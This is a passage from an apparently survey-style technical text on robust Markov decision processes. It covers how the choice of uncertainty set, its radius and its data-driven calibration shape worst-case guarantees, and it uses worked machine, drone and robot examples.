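The five sets give nearly the same result for the first action but not for the one whose nominal outcome is certain. With a chi-square or Kullback-Leibler set, the disturber can only change the weights of outcomes that already have a positive nominal probability, so it cannot affect an action with only one such outcome. With the other three sets, it can make even that action go wrong.

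The right treatment depends on where the certainty comes from. If an outcome is certain because of the rules of a board game, the disturber should not be able to change it. If it is certain only in a simulator that leaves out gusts of wind, a robust policy should probably allow for other outcomes.

### Outcomes that the nominal kernel rules out

The difference can be much larger. Suppose there is also a disastrous state worth −1,000 that the first action never reaches under the nominal kernel, so the nominal average is still 75. For comparison, the last column of the table moves a nominal probability of 0.001 from the state worth 100 to the disastrous state, which lowers the nominal average to 73.9.

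| Set | No disaster state | Nominal probability 0 | Nominal probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.1 | 65.0 | −35.0 | −36.1 |
| Contamination, 0.1 | 67.5 | −32.5 | −33.5 |
| Chi-square, 0.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 58.8 |
| Kullback-Leibler, 0.05 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |
| Wasserstein, 0.2, disaster one unit below the worst state | 65.0 | −77.5 | −78.6 |
| Wasserstein, 0.2, disaster more than 22 units from every other state | 65.0 | 65.0 | 63.9 |

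Under total variation and contamination, the disturber moves a tenth of the probability to the disaster, even if its probability under the nominal kernel is zero. The policy then depends heavily on the worst state in the model, even if the process could not physically reach that state in one step. A robot in the middle of a room would have to plan for being at the bottom of the stairs a tenth of a second later.

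The chi-square and Kullback-Leibler results do not change when the nominal probability is zero. When it is 0.001, the Kullback-Leibler disturber raises it to 0.021 and the chi-square disturber raises it to 0.008. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses this contrast in a proof. Under a Kullback-Leibler set, a row with one certain outcome cannot change, but the disturber can make a transition with nominal probability p certain once the radius reaches log(1/p).

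This matters when the nominal kernel is estimated from data. An outcome with a true probability of 0.001 is missing from 500 independent samples about 61 per cent of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, and a chi-square or Kullback-Leibler set excludes the outcome however large the radius.

Under the Wasserstein distance, the effect of the disaster depends on how close it is to the other states. If it lies just below the worst state, the disturber can move probability to it while using little of the allowed distance. If it is more than 22 units from every other state, the disturber does more damage by moving probability among the ordinary states, so the disaster has no effect. This dependence on distance is often the most sensible behaviour for a robot, because small physical errors lead to nearby states. But the designer has to choose the distance, and physical closeness can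 be misleading, since two positions a centimetre apart may be on opposite sides of a wall.

A designer who prefers total variation can also forbid the disturber from using transitions whose nominal probability is zero. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Kumar and colleagues, includes this option for cases such as a grid in which each move covers only one square. With this restriction, the first action's worst case stays at 65 despite the disaster, and the certain action is still worth 70. The robust choice therefore switches to the certain action, although the distance and the radius are unchanged.

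Experiments that only change the probabilities of familiar outcomes cannot reveal these differences. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested the total variation, chi-square, Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein sets on a problem in which a gambler bets on coin flips. They report that all four sets produced policies that were robust to changes in the model's parameters. But changing the coin's bias adds no new outcomes, so the result is little help in choosing a set when something new can happen.

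### Why equal radii are not equally cautious

Huang and colleagues warn that equal radii for different distances need not describe comparable changes. In the original three-state example, the disturber can make the worst state certain once the radius reaches the following value:

| Distance | Radius |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.9 |
| Contamination | 1 |
| Wasserstein | 1.5 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 2.30 |
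| Chi-square | 9 |

A radius of 1 is therefore total pessimism under the first two but fairly moderate under chi-square. For small changes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is about half the chi-square distance, which is why a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.05 and a chi-square radius of 0.1 gave similar answers.

No conversion works for every action, though. Adjusting the radii to 0.133 for contamination, 0.089 for chi-square and 0.041 for Kullback-Leibler would make all five sets give 65 for the first action, but the worst case for the certain action would still range from 60 under Wasserstein to 70 under chi-square and Kullback-Leibler. One therefore has to decide which errors are plausible before choosing how large they may be, and data can help with the size.

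### Robustness as a penalty on spread

The chi-square formula subtracts a penalty from the nominal average. Adding a penalty to an objective to make its solution better behaved is called regularisation. Many uncertainty sets are equivalent to a regulariser, so an algorithm can compute a penalty instead of searching for the worst distribution.

The clearest case is the L_p distance, (Σ |q(s') − P(s')|^p)^(1/p). The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, and a limit on the L∞ distance gives each probability its own interval, as in the simple set with radius ε at the start. Kumar and colleagues show that for a small enough radius β, the worst-case average is

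P·v − β κ(v),

where κ(v) measures how widely the values are spread:

| Distance | κ(v) | Value for 0, 50 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Half the difference between the highest and lowest values | 50 |
| L2 | Square root of the summed squared deviations from the plain average | 70.7 |
| L∞ | Sum of the upper half of the values minus the sum of the lower half | 100 |

A total variation radius of 0.1 is an L1 radius of 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2 × 50 = 10, as before.

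Unlike the variance in the chi-square formula, κ(v) does not involve the nominal probabilities. It is the same for every action. If the radius is also the same at every state-action pair, the robust Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ P₀(·|s,a)·v ] − γβκ(v).

The last term is the same number in every state, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. As long as the formula holds, the robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy for the nominal kernel, with a lower predicted return. To change the policy, the designer has to use larger radii for the actions whose effects are less certain.

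The formula requires a radius small enough that no distribution in the ball has a negative probability. A single zero in the nominal kernel violates this condition for any positive radius. The formula still gives the right answer for a particular v if the disturber's best shift leaves every probability non-negative, as it did for the first action. For the certain action, it gives 60 when the true worst case is 63, because the state worth 100 already has zero probability and the disturber cannot reduce it.

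Ignoring the condition can produce impossible values. For the machine with γ = 0.9 and a total variation radius of 0.1 at every pair, including the failed state, the formula gives fast running a value of 5.3 and a failed machine a value of −47.4. The second value is negative, even though no reward is, because the calculation gives the failed machine a probability of −0.1 of working at the next step. With forbidden transitions, κ(v) covers only the states that the nominal kernel can reach, so the penalty for the failed state is zero. Fast running is then worth 10/0.28 = 35.7, which is the correct worst-case value.

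The formula's main advantage is speed. With 100 states and 20 actions, Kumar and colleagues found that robust value iteration for an SA-rectangular L1 set took 1.4 times as long as ordinary value iteration when using the formula, and 16,714 times as long when using a general linear programming solver. This comparison somewhat overstates the formula's advantage, since sorting the values also solves the L1 problem without a solver.

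An algorithm can use the same structure to find the form of the worst kernel. The disturber shifts probability from the same high-value states to the same low-value states at every state-action pair, and only the size of the shift varies with the radius. In their policy-gradient paper, Kumar and colleagues call this a rank-one perturbation of the nominal kernel and use it to calculate how the robust return changes with the policy.

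Contamination does change the policy, even with the same R everywhere. The equation is then

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ(1 − R) P₀(·|s,a)·v ] + γR min v.

The last term is again a constant, so the robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy for the smaller discount factor γ(1 − R). The actor becomes more short-sighted because at every step there is a chance R that its earlier actions will no longer affect what happens next.

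This can make an actor less careful. With γ = 0.99, the nominal value of the machine is 100.8 for slow running and 91.7 for fast running, so an ordinary operator runs it slowly to protect it. With R = 0.05, the values are 56.3 for slow and 65.1 for fast, so the robust operator runs it fast. The machine may well break anyway, and running it fast earns a higher reward until it does.

### Penalties on the policy

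Many reinforcement learning algorithms already used a regulariser that penalises policies for putting nearly all their probability on one action, to help with exploration and make learning more stable. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) prove in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that such a penalty is equivalent to a worst case over uncertain rewards when the transition kernel is known.

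For example, suppose the list of rewards for a state's actions can be wrong by a Euclidean distance of at most b. The worst case then subtracts b √(Σ π(a|s)²) from the policy's expected reward. This penalty has the same form as the one for S-rectangular kernels under Euclidean distance, so it also favours policies that randomise.

Uncertain transitions add a second penalty, which depends on both the policy and the value function, hence the "twice" in the title. Derman and colleagues conclude that a penalty on the policy alone accounts for uncertain rewards but not uncertain dynamics. They also mention work by Eysenbach and Levine that connects one common policy penalty, based on entropy, to some changes in the dynamics, so the distinction is not quite that sharp.

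The second penalty needed a correction. The earlier conference version, *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021), penalised the size of the value function. Kumar and colleagues point out that this version did not require the errors in a row of the kernel to sum to zero, so the altered probabilities might not sum to 1. In the three-state example, adding 1,000 to every value would raise the Euclidean size from 112 to 1,820, but the spread κ(v) would stay at 70.7 and moving probability between the states would do no more harm than before.

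### Robustness as risk aversion

A risk-averse actor values a gamble at less than its expected reward, even when it knows the probabilities exactly. One standard form of risk aversion leads to the same calculation as facing a disturber that is penalized for changing the probabilities.

Suppose the disturber can choose any q but has to pay α for each unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence. The result is

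min over q of [ q·v + α KL(q‖P) ] = −α log Σ P(s') e^(−v(s')/α).

The right-hand side is called the entropic risk measure. It is the guaranteed amount that an actor with the utility function −e^(−v/α) would consider as good as the gamble. With α = 115, the first action is worth 69.7 to such an actor. As α grows, the actor becomes less sensitive to risk, approaching indifference, and the value rises towards 75. As α shrinks towards zero, the value falls towards the worst outcome, which here is 0.

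If the divergence is limited, the Kullback-Leibler dual also subtracts αρ from this amount and takes the maximum over α. At the best α, αρ is 5.8 and the result is 63.9. Grand-Clément identifies this maximum as the entropic value at risk. With a Kullback-Leibler set, the actor's degree of risk aversion therefore adjusts to each gamble.

When the next-state value has a normal distribution, the best α is the standard deviation divided by √(2ρ), according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). Putting this α into the dual gives a worst-case value √(2ρ) standard deviations below the average. For the three-state example, the same formula gives 64.4, close to the exact 63.9.

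The survey also describes a line of work in control in which an adversary can change the noise in any way but incurs a Kullback-Leibler penalty. If the noise is normal with variance σ² and the adversary shifts its mean by w, the divergence is w²/(2σ²), so the penalty is proportional to the square of the shift, as it is for the disturber in Morimoto and Doya's game.

Other attitudes to risk correspond to other uncertainty sets. The conditional value at risk at level λ is the average of the worst fraction λ of outcomes. Grand-Clément shows that its set contains every distribution with q(s') ≤ P(s')/λ. At λ = 0.9, the actor ignores the best tenth of outcomes, and the first action is worth 72.2. The total variation result is 0.9 × 72.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 65, where 0 is the value of the worst state. Total variation thus combines conditional value at risk with a fixed chance of the worst state in the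 model.

In a task with many steps, an SA-rectangular set applies the risk measure again at each step, which can give a different value from applying it once to the total return. Suppose an actor flips two fair coins in succession and earns 1 for each head, without discounting. At λ = ½, each flip is worth 0 because the worst half of its outcomes is tails, so applying the measure at each step values the two flips at 0. Applying it once to the total return gives ½, because the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the worst half of those outcomes averages ½.

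If a single draw decided the total with those same probabilities, the step-by-step calculation would also give ½. The timing of the uncertainty therefore affects the value even when the distribution of the return is the same. Many small risks get a lower value than one large risk because the disturber can act against the actor at each one.

Applying the risk measure to the total return would avoid this, but Grand-Clément shows that the corresponding uncertainty set limits changes along a whole trajectory. This links different states and times, so the set is no longer rectangular. He also reports that, without discounting and under fairly general conditions, the entropic risk measure (including its two extremes, the average and the worst outcome) is the only one whose step-by-step value depends solely on the distribution of the return. Penalizing the disturber at a fixed rate for Kullback-Leibler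 divergence therefore makes the timing irrelevant, but giving it a new limit at every step does not.

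## How large should the uncertainty set be, and what does it then guarantee?

A larger uncertainty set is more likely to contain the real kernel, but it gives a lower guaranteed return. If the policy will run in the environment that produced the data, the designer can use statistics to calculate how large the set must be for a chosen level of confidence. If the environment may change after training, the designer also has to decide how large a change to allow for.

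### The guarantee

Suppose a designer builds the uncertainty set U from data, using a method that captures the true kernel P_true with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π, P_true) ≥ min over P in U of J(π, P), for every policy π.

The proof takes two lines:

1. If U contains P_true, the minimum over U cannot exceed J(π, P_true), whatever π is.
2. U contains P_true with probability at least 1 − δ.

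The probability is over the random draw of the dataset. If many designers each collected their own dataset and used the same method, at most a fraction δ of them would get a set that does not contain the true kernel.

The inequality holds for all policies at once, so it also holds for the one an algorithm picks after searching through them with the same data. Ordinary optimisation on an estimated model lacks this protection, because the search tends to pick policies whose returns the model overstates. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, gives an example in which the return predicted by ordinary optimisation is not a valid guarantee at any finite sample size, once the required confidence is high enough.

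If U misses the true kernel, the theorem promises nothing about the return.

### A radius from data

The operator needs an interval for each of the machine's two failure probabilities. One standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses to build uncertainty sets. The upper limit of the 95 per cent interval is the failure probability at which the chance of seeing no more failures than the operator observed would be 2.5 per cent.

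Suppose the operator tests the machine on a bench, repairing it after each failure. Slow running fails 50 times in 1,000 steps, which gives an upper limit of 0.065 and a worst-case value of 37.8. The results for fast running depend on how long the operator tests it:

| Steps run fast | Failures | 95 per cent interval | Worst-case value of fast running | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.012 to 0.317 | 26.0 | Slow |
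| 100 | 10 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 38.7 | Fast |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.082 to 0.120 | 48.0 | Fast |

The estimated failure probability is 0.10 in every row. The robust policy avoids fast running only while there is little evidence about it.

Each upper limit is too low with probability at most 0.025. By the union bound, the probability that at least one limit is too low is at most the sum of these probabilities, 0.05, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.95.

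With many next states, designers often use an L1 ball around the estimated distribution. The usual radius comes from a bound that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, prove a slightly coarser version as follows, for S states, A actions and n samples per state-action pair:

1. The L1 distance between the estimated and true distributions is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states.
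2. For one fixed group, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples strays from its expected value. The chance that the estimate is too high by ψ/2 or more is at most e^(−nψ²/2).
3. There are 2^S − 2 groups to check, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states. By the union bound, the L1 distance is at least ψ with probability at most (2^S − 2)e^(−nψ²/2).
4. There are SA pairs, so each may fail with probability δ/(SA). Setting the bound in step 3 equal to this and solving for ψ gives the radius.

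ψ = √( (2/n) log( SA(2^S − 2)/δ ) )

For 20 states, 5 actions, 1,000 samples per pair and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 0.21, which lets the disturber move about 10 per cent of the probability at every pair. With 100 samples per pair it is about 0.66, or 33 per cent. Halving the radius takes four times as much data. To keep the radius constant, the number of samples per pair, n, has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of states, S. The number of pairs also grows with S, so the total dataset grows roughly with S².

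This radius has to work for any true distribution, so it's often far too large for a particular one. If an action leads to all 20 states with equal probability, the estimate from 1,000 samples is off by about 0.11 on average. If it always leads to the same state, the estimate is exactly right, but the radius is still 0.21.

Prior knowledge can reduce the radius. If the designer knows that each action can lead to only two particular states, there are two groups to check instead of about a million, and the radius falls to 0.13. Petrik and Russell also consider problems where the designer knows how the states rank by value, for example that more stock is never worse than less. The disturber then only moves probability from better states to worse ones, so about S groups matter and the radius is 0.15.

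### How small errors compound

The usual way to bound how far errors in the kernel compound is the simulation lemma. If two kernels differ by at most ε in L1 distance at every state-action pair, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the returns of any one policy under the two kernels differ by at most

γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.9 and the radius of 0.207 from 1,000 samples, this bound is 9.3. Returns can only range from 0 to 10, so the bound is almost uninformative.

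Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that much of this pessimism comes from the proof. The standard argument lets the model misplace another ε/2 of the probability at every step. After ten steps it has misplaced 104 per cent, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the two kernels still place in the same states. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of this overlap survives each step, so a third of it is left after ten steps. Their bound is

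1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

For γ = 0.9, 20 states and 5 actions, the two bounds are:

| Samples per pair | L1 radius | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.655 | 29.5 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.207 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. If a state gives a reward of 1 per step and the process never leaves it, its value is 10. If, under a second kernel, the process leaves with probability 0.104 at each step and receives no reward afterwards, the value falls to 5.2. As in the machine example, a small failure probability applies at every step.

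The L1 set would assign this state a value of 5.2 even if the process had stayed there in all 1,000 samples. Clopper-Pearson intervals for all 2,000 transition probabilities, with the same overall confidence, would give it about 9.1, because 1,000 identical outcomes are strong evidence that the process rarely leaves. Intervals aren't always better. If an action leads to all 20 states with equal probability, they allow the disturber to move more than twice as much probability as the L1 ball does.

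The loss from choosing a policy with the wrong model can be larger than the error in evaluating one policy, because the model may understate the best policy's return and overstate the chosen policy's. Lobel and Parr note that twice the evaluation error covers both mistakes, which limits the loss to 9.6 with 1,000 samples. The robust policy has a smaller provable limit of 6.5. Its true return is at least its robust value, which is at least the robust value of the truly best policy. The best policy's worst kernel is at most two radii from the true kernel, and Lobel and Parr's bound for that distance is 6.5, so its robust value is at most 6.5 below its true return. Both limits are for the worst case, so they don't show that the robust policy does better in a typical problem.

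The same bound limits the loss in return if the true kernel is just outside the set. If the kernel is within an L1 distance of 0.02 of some member at every state-action pair, the return is at most 0.83 below the robust value.

### Sets that are not confidence regions

So far the set has been a confidence region, meaning that it contains the true kernel with high probability. Petrik and Russell show that the guarantee needs less than this. Let π be the computed policy and v its robust value function. It is enough that, in every state s and for the action a that π takes there,

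min over p in U(s,a) of p·v ≤ p_true·v.

If this holds, updating v once with the true kernel cannot lower any of its entries. Repeating the update can't lower them either, and it converges to the true value of π, so the true value is at least v.

A set that contains the true distribution satisfies this condition for every possible list of next-state values, although the proof uses only one. An example from Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, shows how wasteful this can be. An action leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The data leave much doubt about how the probability divides between the first two states, but suggest that the third is rare. An L1 ball with 80 per cent confidence needs a radius of 0.277, almost entirely because of the doubt about the first two. That doubt is harmless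 because they pay the same. But the disturber can use the whole radius to make the third state more likely, which lowers the guaranteed reward to 0.025. Considering only the uncertainty in the reward itself gives a guarantee of about 0.15 with the same confidence. (Lobo and colleagues report 0.17.)

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to v, because it requires values fixed before seeing the data and the algorithm computes v from that data. For values between 0 and 10 fixed in advance, 1,000 samples per pair would require a safety margin of only 0.62 on the average next-state value, while the L1 ball can require up to 1.04.

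Petrik and Russell avoid this problem with Bayesian statistics. The designer starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible kernels, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Once the data are in, v is fixed and only the kernel remains uncertain. This changes the meaning of the guarantee. Given this dataset, the return is at least the robust value with posterior probability 1 − δ, a probability that is only as trustworthy as the prior.

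The simplest Bayesian set is a credible region. An algorithm draws many kernels from the posterior, measures their distances from the posterior average at each pair, and picks the smallest radius that includes a fraction 1 − δ/(SA) of them. The region can use an informative prior, but it still protects against every list of values. Lobo and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, any credible region must be larger than necessary in some direction, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of states. For 20 states and 95 per cent confidence at each pair, their formula gives 3.3.

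Petrik and Russell's own method, RSVF, solves the robust problem, builds a small set that only has to be safe for the resulting value function, and solves the problem again. The new solution may have a different value function, so RSVF keeps every value function it has found and makes the set safe for all of them. It stops when the set is already safe for the latest one. It may never stop, in which case the designer can use credible regions for the state-action pairs where the set is still not safe.

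At each state-action pair, Lobo and colleagues' algorithm computes the one-step return under many kernels drawn from the posterior, then uses a low percentile of those returns instead of the worst case over an explicit set. For a given v, this is equivalent to using an SA-rectangular set that depends on v, so the update is still a γ-contraction. With 20 states and δ = 0.05, the algorithm uses the 0.25th percentile.

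A method with 95 per cent confidence should be wrong about 5 per cent of the time; if it is never wrong, its set is larger than necessary. Petrik and Russell checked this on a single transition to five states, using 200 simulated datasets for each sample size. The Hoeffding sets and credible regions were never wrong, while RSVF was wrong about 5 per cent of the time. But on two complete decision processes, RSVF was never wrong either. The union bound over all state-action pairs and the product structure of the set both add some unnecessary caution.

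Other recent methods use additional structure in the problem. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) starts from a coupled set and relaxes it in stages, trading tightness for speed while keeping a probabilistic guarantee. Its sets were substantially tighter than those from separate intervals. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) updates the set during the mission. The agent initially treats every type of threat as possible at each location, then rules out types as its observations make them implausible. This shrinks the SA-rectangular set and makes the policy less cautious.

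### Changes that more data cannot reveal

All these methods assume that the data come from the environment in which the policy will run. If that environment changes, more data can make the uncertainty set less likely to cover the new one. Suppose the operator tests the machine in a cool workshop and then moves it to a hot one, where fast running fails with probability 0.25. The interval from 20 steps of testing reached 0.317, so it happened to include the new probability. The interval from 1,000 steps is a more precise estimate for the cool workshop, but it stops at 0.120 and excludes the new probability.

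The two kinds of error therefore need separate allowances. If the estimate is within ψ of the training kernel, and the training kernel is within κ of the deployment kernel, then a radius of ψ + κ covers both. This works for distances that obey the triangle inequality, such as L1 and Wasserstein, but not for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. More data reduces ψ but not κ. If heat can add at most 0.05 to the failure probability, the upper limit for fast running should be 0.170 instead of 0.120. Even unlimited testing in the cool workshop would only lower that limit to 0.15.

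Ramani proves a similar split for problems in which an unknown distribution generates a random disturbance at every step. The loss from using the robust policy in a different environment is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on the radius, which can shrink as the sample grows. The second is proportional to the distance between the training and deployment distributions, and more training data does not reduce it.

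Li, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model*, also treat the two errors separately. They estimate the simulator's kernel from samples, then solve a game in which the disturber can change it within limits the designer sets. They prove that a polynomial number of samples is enough to find a nearly optimal policy for this game, but the samples cannot show whether the limits are right. In their example, deployment can lead to a state that the simulator never reaches. The robust action changes once the limit on the probability of reaching that state exceeds 0.02, but no number of simulator runs could show whether the limit should be 0.01 or 0.03.

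κ has to come from elsewhere. Physical limits are the best source where they exist, such as the heaviest load a robot may carry, the lowest voltage at which its controller will operate, or the range of friction coefficients for the floors it will meet. The designer can run the simulator at these extremes and measure how far the next-state distributions move. Records from earlier deployments can also help if the next change will resemble the previous ones. Otherwise κ is a judgement, and the guarantee is conditional on it. A 95 per cent confidence level for the sampling error does not account for the chance that κ is too small.

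A designer who finds it hard to choose a radius can list scenarios instead. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds its set from mixtures of several kernels, such as one for each possible pattern of customer demand at a shop. The spread between the kernels determines the size of the set, so the designer has to decide which scenarios to include but doesn't have to choose a radius.

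### What a larger radius costs

Ramani's bounds show that, for a fixed amount of data, a larger radius makes the guarantee more likely to hold but loosens the bound on how far the policy can fall short of the best one.

The cost under the nominal kernel often comes in jumps, because the policy stays the same until another one has a better worst case. To see this on the machine, take the original worst cases of 0.25 for fast running and 0.06 for slow, and scale their distances from the nominal probabilities by a common factor:

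| Scale | Worst failure probabilities, fast and slow | Robust choice | Guaranteed return | Nominal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100, 0.050 | Fast | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.138, 0.053 | Fast | 44.7 | 52.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.175, 0.055 | Slow | 40.1 | 41.4 |
| 1 | 0.250, 0.060 | Slow | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| 2 | 0.400, 0.070 | Slow | 36.8 | 41.4 |

Up to a scale of 0.43, enlarging the set lowers the guarantee but leaves the return under the nominal kernel unchanged, because the operator still runs the machine fast. At 0.43, the nominal return drops by 11.2. Increasing the scale from 0.5 to 2 doesn't reduce it further, and it extends the protection to much worse kernels. A designer who has to rely on judgement can compute such a table before deployment and look for a radius just before a large drop in nominal return, or well after one.

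In experiments, robustness can substantially reduce performance under the nominal model. Morimoto's simulated robot, for example, stood up less often with the robust controller when friction was the same as in training.

Lobo and colleagues measured what excessive caution costs when the kernel is uncertain. They trained policies with several kinds of set and tested them on other kernels from the same posterior. The table gives the return that each policy exceeded under 95 per cent of the test kernels:

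| Method | Swimming up a river | Managing an inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0 |
| Credible region, L1 | 67.3 | 370 |
| Credible region, L1 with optimised weights | 67.9 | 454 |
| Percentile method | 68.5 | 458 |

The Hoeffding set did worst on both tasks, even though these are returns under unfavourable kernels, where a cautious policy should do well. In the inventory problem, the Hoeffding set's policy earned nothing. Most of the improvement in that problem came from switching to a credible region, and most of the rest came from optimising the region's weights. Dropping the region added only about 1 per cent. The test kernels came from the same posterior as the training kernels, so the experiment doesn't show how the Bayesian methods would do with a bad prior.

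A robust policy can also have a higher average return if the environment changes. Li, Ren and colleagues tested policies in a small example under random changes as well as the worst ones. When the allowed changes were large, the robust policy had a higher average return than the policy optimal for the simulator.

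## Is SA-rectangularity too pessimistic, and what can replace it?

SA-rectangularity can be very pessimistic when one hidden cause affects several states, because it lets the disturber combine conditions that never occur together. Researchers have proposed several kinds of uncertainty set that keep some of the links between states, but each lacks a property that makes SA-rectangular problems easy to solve.

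### What independence costs

Suppose a drone has to fly through two gaps, one after the other, in a steady wind of unknown strength t, which can be anything from −0.4 to 0.4. The wind helps at one gap as much as it hurts at the other, so the drone clears the first with probability 0.5 + t and the second with probability 0.5 − t. Each gap it clears is worth 1, it flies on even if it misses the first, and there is no discounting. The expected total is

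(0.5 + t) + (0.5 − t) = 1.0,

whatever the wind. The SA-rectangular extension of this set lets the disturber choose a different wind at each gap. It picks −0.4 at the first and 0.4 at the second, so the drone clears each gap with probability 0.1 and the guarantee falls to 0.2.

A guarantee that is too low does harm only if it changes the policy. For example, if the drone could take a detour worth 0.8 for certain, an actor that plans with the extension would take it and needlessly lose 0.2.

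Product sets still give a valid guarantee here, and it would be exact if the wind could change between the gaps. They suit problems where separate causes can all be at their worst together, such as a worn motor in one part of a task and a wet floor in another.

If the errors at 100 state-action pairs are statistically independent, they will almost never all be bad at once. When the pairs matter equally and each error has a standard deviation of σ, the sum of the errors has a standard deviation of 10σ. A product set that allows an error of σ at each pair allows a total error of 100σ. Li and colleagues note that statistically optimal uncertainty sets are often not rectangular, and point to ellipsoids around the maximum likelihood estimate. An ellipsoid allows a large error at one pair only if the errors elsewhere are small.

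*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares volumes to show how much a product set adds. A circle fills 79 per cent of the smallest square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25 per cent of its cube. Most of the cube lies near its corners, where many errors are large at the same time. The effect on the guarantee is smaller than the difference in volume suggests. When errors are small and matter equally, the disturber can do √n times as much damage in an n-dimensional cube as in the ball, which is about 3 times as much in ten dimensions, where the cube has 400 times the volume.

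### A limit on the number of deviations

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* starts with a product set and limits the number of states that can deviate from the nominal kernel to k. Suppose the drone has to clear ten gaps, and its probability of clearing each one is 0.5 under the nominal kernel and 0.1 in the worst case. The expected number of gaps cleared is 5.0 under the nominal kernel, at least 1.0 under the product set, and at least 4.2 if at most two gaps can deviate.

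The limit can come from a rough estimate of how often gaps deviate. If each gap has an independent 5 per cent chance of deviating, more than two of the ten will deviate only about 1.2 per cent of the time. This reasoning fails if the deviations share a cause. A storm that affects all ten gaps would break the limit, and the guarantee of 4.2 would no longer hold.

How hard the problem is depends on what the actor can see. The NP-hardness result mentioned earlier is for a disturber that fixes the deviations in advance. The survey *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) adds that this version is tractable when only the rewards are uncertain. In the adaptive version, the disturber decides during the run when to deviate, and the actor sees how many deviations it has used. Dynamic programming then works again, with the number of deviations left, j, as part of the state:

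v_j(s) = max over a of min{ P₀(·|s,a)·(r + γv_j), min over p in U(s,a) of p·(r + γv_(j−1)) }.

The disturber either follows the nominal distribution and keeps all j deviations, or uses one and has j − 1 left. When j = 0, only the nominal term remains. Grand-Clément writes this as a turn-based game on k + 1 copies of the states, which has the same structure as an SA-rectangular problem.

For the machine, with the original worst-case failure probabilities of 0.25 for fast running and 0.06 for slow, the equation gives:

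| Deviations left | Robust choice | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 52.6 |
| 1 | Fast | 45.5 |
| 2 | Slow | 41.4 |
| 3 | Slow | 41.0 |
| No limit | Slow | 39.0 |

With two deviations left, the disturber does best never to use them, because they do more damage by keeping the operator cautious. Using them would raise the failure probability of slow running only from 0.05 to 0.06, and the operator could then safely go back to running the machine fast.

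To follow this policy, the operator has to know how many deviations are left. But an operator who sees the machine survive a step can't tell whether its failure probability was 0.05 or 0.06. Grand-Clément calls this a significant departure from the usual robust model, in which the actor observes only states and actions. It is reasonable to assume the operator can count deviations when they are visible events, such as power cuts, but not when they are small changes in a probability.

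In 2016 the same researchers, Mannor, Mebel and Xu, generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets. In their setting, each run has a fixed number of steps and visits each state at most once. After each step, the actor learns which distributions the disturber chose for the state just left. At least one kernel in U must match all the disturber's choices along a run, so its earlier choices restrict its later ones. U is k-rectangular if, for any group of states still to come, the disturber's past choices can leave it with at most k different sets of options.

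An S-rectangular set has k = 1, because past choices never restrict later ones. A limit of K deviations gives k = K + 1, because the number of deviations left can be anything from 0 to K. The algorithm adds a label to the state to record which possibilities remain, then uses ordinary robust dynamic programming. The labels multiply the number of states by at most k.

No finite k is enough for the steady wind, because t can take infinitely many values, and once the first gap has revealed t, only one distribution is possible at the second gap. If the designer allows only five wind strengths, six labels suffice, one for "any of the five" and one for each strength, and the algorithm finds the correct guarantee of 1.0. With a general list of scenarios, however, the label has to record which ones are still possible, and twenty scenarios can produce more than a million combinations. Grand-Clément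 also finds it unclear how to extend k-rectangularity to tasks without a fixed end.

### Kernels built from shared factors

Another way to link states is to build the whole kernel from a few shared parts. Goh and colleagues introduced this model for evaluating policies, and Goyal and Grand-Clément extended it to finding optimal ones in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018). The kernel has the form

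P(s'|s,a) = Σ u_i(s,a) w_i(s'),

with the sum running over the factors i. Each factor w_i is a next-state distribution, and the weights u_i(s,a) are known, non-negative and sum to 1. In a medical model, for instance, the factors could be recovery, slow decline and sudden complications, with each combination of health state and treatment giving a different mix of the three.

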